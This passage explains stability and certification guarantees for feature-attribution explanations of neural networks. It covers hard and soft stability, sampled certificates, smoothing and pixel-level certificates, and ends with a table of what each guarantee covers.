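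Some methods guarantee only that small changes will not undermine an explanation. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) study explanations that select important variables and mask the rest. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a network to recognize a sea turtle. Restoring three more parts changed the prediction to a coral reef.

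An explanation is hard stable at radius r if restoring any r or fewer masked variables leaves the prediction unchanged. Soft stability measures the share of these restorations that leave it unchanged, called the stability rate. In "not very good", the explanation "not" is hard stable at radius 2 because every copy containing it has a negative score. The explanation "good" has a positive score alone, but only half the copies containing it do, so its stability rate at radius 2 is 50%. When r is at least the number of masked variables, a hard-stable explanation is a sufficient reason on the masked copies.

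A random sample is enough to estimate the stability rate of any network. If 59 random restorations all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of restorations would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it doesn't rule out restorations that change the prediction.

For a small radius, we can check every case. If an explanation selects 10 of 100 variables and the radius is three, there are 121,576 ways to restore up to three of the other 90. Checking them all takes about two minutes at 1,000 network runs per second. With a radius of ten, the same check would take about 200 years.

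Earlier certificates of hard stability relied on smoothing, which replaces the network's output with its average over many randomly altered inputs. This average changes more slowly than the original output, so researchers can prove a bound on how much it changes. Jin and colleagues stress that the guarantee then applies to the smoothed network, not the original.

In the running example, if each word has a 50% chance of being kept, the average score for "not very good" is +0.25. The original network returns −1, so smoothing reverses the verdict. Milder smoothing distorts the score less, and with an 88% chance of keeping each word, the average is −0.56. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing can make explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy.

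*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to the explanation itself. It treats an attribution map as a set of pixel labels and certifies which labels stay the same when the image changes slightly. This protects against erratic explanations but does not establish faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the top-left corner would also be perfectly stable.

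### What each guarantee covers

| Explanation | Inputs covered | What stays guaranteed | Model described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR interactions | All 2^n masked copies | The exact score | The network |
| Sufficient reason | Every input in a stated range that keeps certain values | The class | The network |
| ViTaX | Every input that changes only certain variables, by a limited amount | One chosen class does not overtake the current one | The network |
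| Sampled stability | Masked copies that keep the selected variables, plus up to r others | The class, in an estimated share of cases | The network |
| Pixel-level certificate | Images close to the original | The label of a pixel in the explanation | A smoothed attribution method |

Interactions and sufficient reasons can complement each other if the network is small enough for a verifier. In the three-variable network, x₂ has an interaction of −4, which indicates that it can favor class 2. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is +4, which suggests that x₁ cancels this effect. But the verifier's counterexample, (1, 4, 0), shows that a larger x₂ can still change the class.
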